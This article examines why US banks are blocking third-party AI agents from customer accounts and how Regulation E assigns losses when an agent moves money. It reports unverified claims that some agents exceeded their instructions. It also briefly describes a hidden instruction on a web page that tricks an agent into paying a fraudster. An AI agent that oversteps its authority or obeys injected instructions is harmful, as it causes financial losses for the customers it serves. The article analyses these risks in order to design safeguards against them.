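| Citi | Doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions, but lets customers share read-only data through certain providers |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents, according to people familiar with the decision |
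| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents |
| Wells Fargo | Reserves the right to block them, and may treat their requests as the customer's own |

JPMorgan gave security as its main reason, warning on the results call of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). A shared password is a poor way to delegate because it lets the agent do everything the customer can do online, when the task may need only one payment a month.

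Bank of America told CNBC on 14 October that a person should approve money leaving an account. It was also working with agent providers to keep customers from losing track of money an agent has moved. If an agent splits $5,000 among three investment apps, for example, the customer may not know which company to ask for it. Until somebody settles who is liable, the bank may have to refund a payment that the customer's own agent made.

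A week later, reports appeared that some customers' agents had gone beyond their instructions. The first was *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article that relied on unnamed sources. In most cases, the customer had given the agent permission and a password. Some agents had also contacted call centres.

The claim that agents exceeded their instructions needs caution. Mills also reports that many banks can't tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. A bank that doesn't know what the customer asked for can hardly be sure the agent did something else. Morgan Stanley said it hadn't seen any rogue agents on its platforms. Beliūnas (2026), in the financial technology newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers*, points out that the most alarming claims remained unverified and that the blocks had started before the Axios report.

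### Security or cheap deposits

Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. This money has stayed there largely because customers rarely shop around for better rates, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Wake Up $1.6 Trillion in Sleepy Bank Deposits* (2026). An agent could compare rates every night. A customer with $10,000 in a checking account earns $10 a year at the US average rate of 0.1%, but would earn $330 to $500 at the 3.3% to 5% available elsewhere.

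Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on those deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This is an upper estimate because it assumes the banks would have to pay the full rate on every dollar. Bankers themselves have warned regulators that agents could move idle deposits. Apollo's chief economist argued more broadly that widespread use of such agents could erode the cheap deposits that banks use to fund lending. That would raise costs for borrowers, but it is an odd reason to stop customers from earning more on their own money.

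Agents are unlikely to sweep up deposits soon because of technical hurdles and customers' inertia, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). Schwab's chief executive, Richard Wurster, gets a daily count of blocked agents and said the number was small because few people were using agents for their finances.

The two motives are hard to separate because both would lead a bank to block transfers and allow read-only access. But a bank that cares mainly about security should let agents move money once it can identify them and the customer confirms each transfer. If it still blocks transfers to the customer's own savings account at a competitor, or charges heavily for them, it is more likely protecting its deposits. Beliūnas reports that the large banks are already building their own agents and negotiating over selling access to outside ones, so they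 may well profit from a restriction they introduced for safety.

### What Regulation E does with a shared password

Regulation E, a US rule, limits how much consumers can lose when someone steals money electronically from their accounts. If a thief uses a stolen password and the customer reports the theft within two business days of discovering it, the customer loses at most $50. A later report raises the maximum to $500, and customers can lose more than that if they don't report a fraudulent transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.

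This protection covers only unauthorised transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer initiates it without actual authority and the customer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by a person the customer gave the card or password to, until the customer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary applies this exclusion even when the person exceeds their authority. If a customer lends a card to a brother to withdraw $50 and he takes $500, the customer bears the whole loss.

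By analogy, a customer who gives an agent a password to pay a $120 electricity bill would have to bear the loss if the agent sends $1,200. A banking industry source in the Dunya News report reads the rule this way, saying such transfers can't count as unauthorised if the customer shared the password.

The analogy is imperfect, because the rule defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. If a company runs the agent, the customer may have given the password to that company. If the agent runs on the customer's own computer, it may be only a tool, and the customer would have initiated the transfer. The customer probably pays in both cases.

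The bank would probably have to cover most of the loss, however, if a criminal stole the password from the agent's provider. The customer didn't give the criminal the password, and the commentary treats transfers as unauthorised when a criminal gets a password by fraud or robbery. The hardest case is when a hidden instruction on a web page tricks the customer's agent into paying a fraudster. The agent had the password legitimately, but the fraudster caused the payment, and the rule doesn't make clear who initiated it.

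Banks have tried to use their terms to settle who is responsible when a customer's AI agent acts wrongly. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, effective from 24 November, tells customers that requests from an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a stronger clause from the agreement itself, under which an agent's instructions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that major banks are telling customers they are on their own if their agent makes a mistake or gets hacked.

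The Wells Fargo clause largely repeats what Regulation E probably already implies about mistakes, but it may not hold up in cases of hacking. The statute behind the regulation doesn't let consumers sign away their rights under it. It also makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and a clause that calls every transfer authorised can't replace that proof. Businesses are more exposed because Regulation E covers only consumers' accounts, while Faisal reports that the clause also applies to business banking. Lawyers expect disputes over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

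### Supervisors turn to the banks' terms

Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions in October, though officials thought the law might need clarifying on how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when something goes wrong. By December, regulators were also increasingly scrutinising banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts.

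It is consistent to welcome banks blocking agents while questioning terms that make customers liable for every loss. A bank that blocks an agent uses its control to prevent a loss. If it instead lets the agent in unchecked and charges every loss to the customer, it still has that control but little reason to improve its checks. Making the bank pay for every loss would also be a mistake, because customers would have less reason to choose a careful agent and providers would have less reason to build one.

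Much of the difficulty comes from the shared password. A bank could instead give each agent its own login, with permission to pay only certain companies and up to $200 a day. A customer who checks the account every three days could then lose at most $600 before noticing a problem, and could cancel the agent's access without changing the password. The bank could also distinguish the agent's payments from the customer's, which would make it practical to divide the losses. The bank would pay when its system lets through a payment above the limit, the provider when its agent ignores a clear instruction, and the customer when the instructions were wrong.
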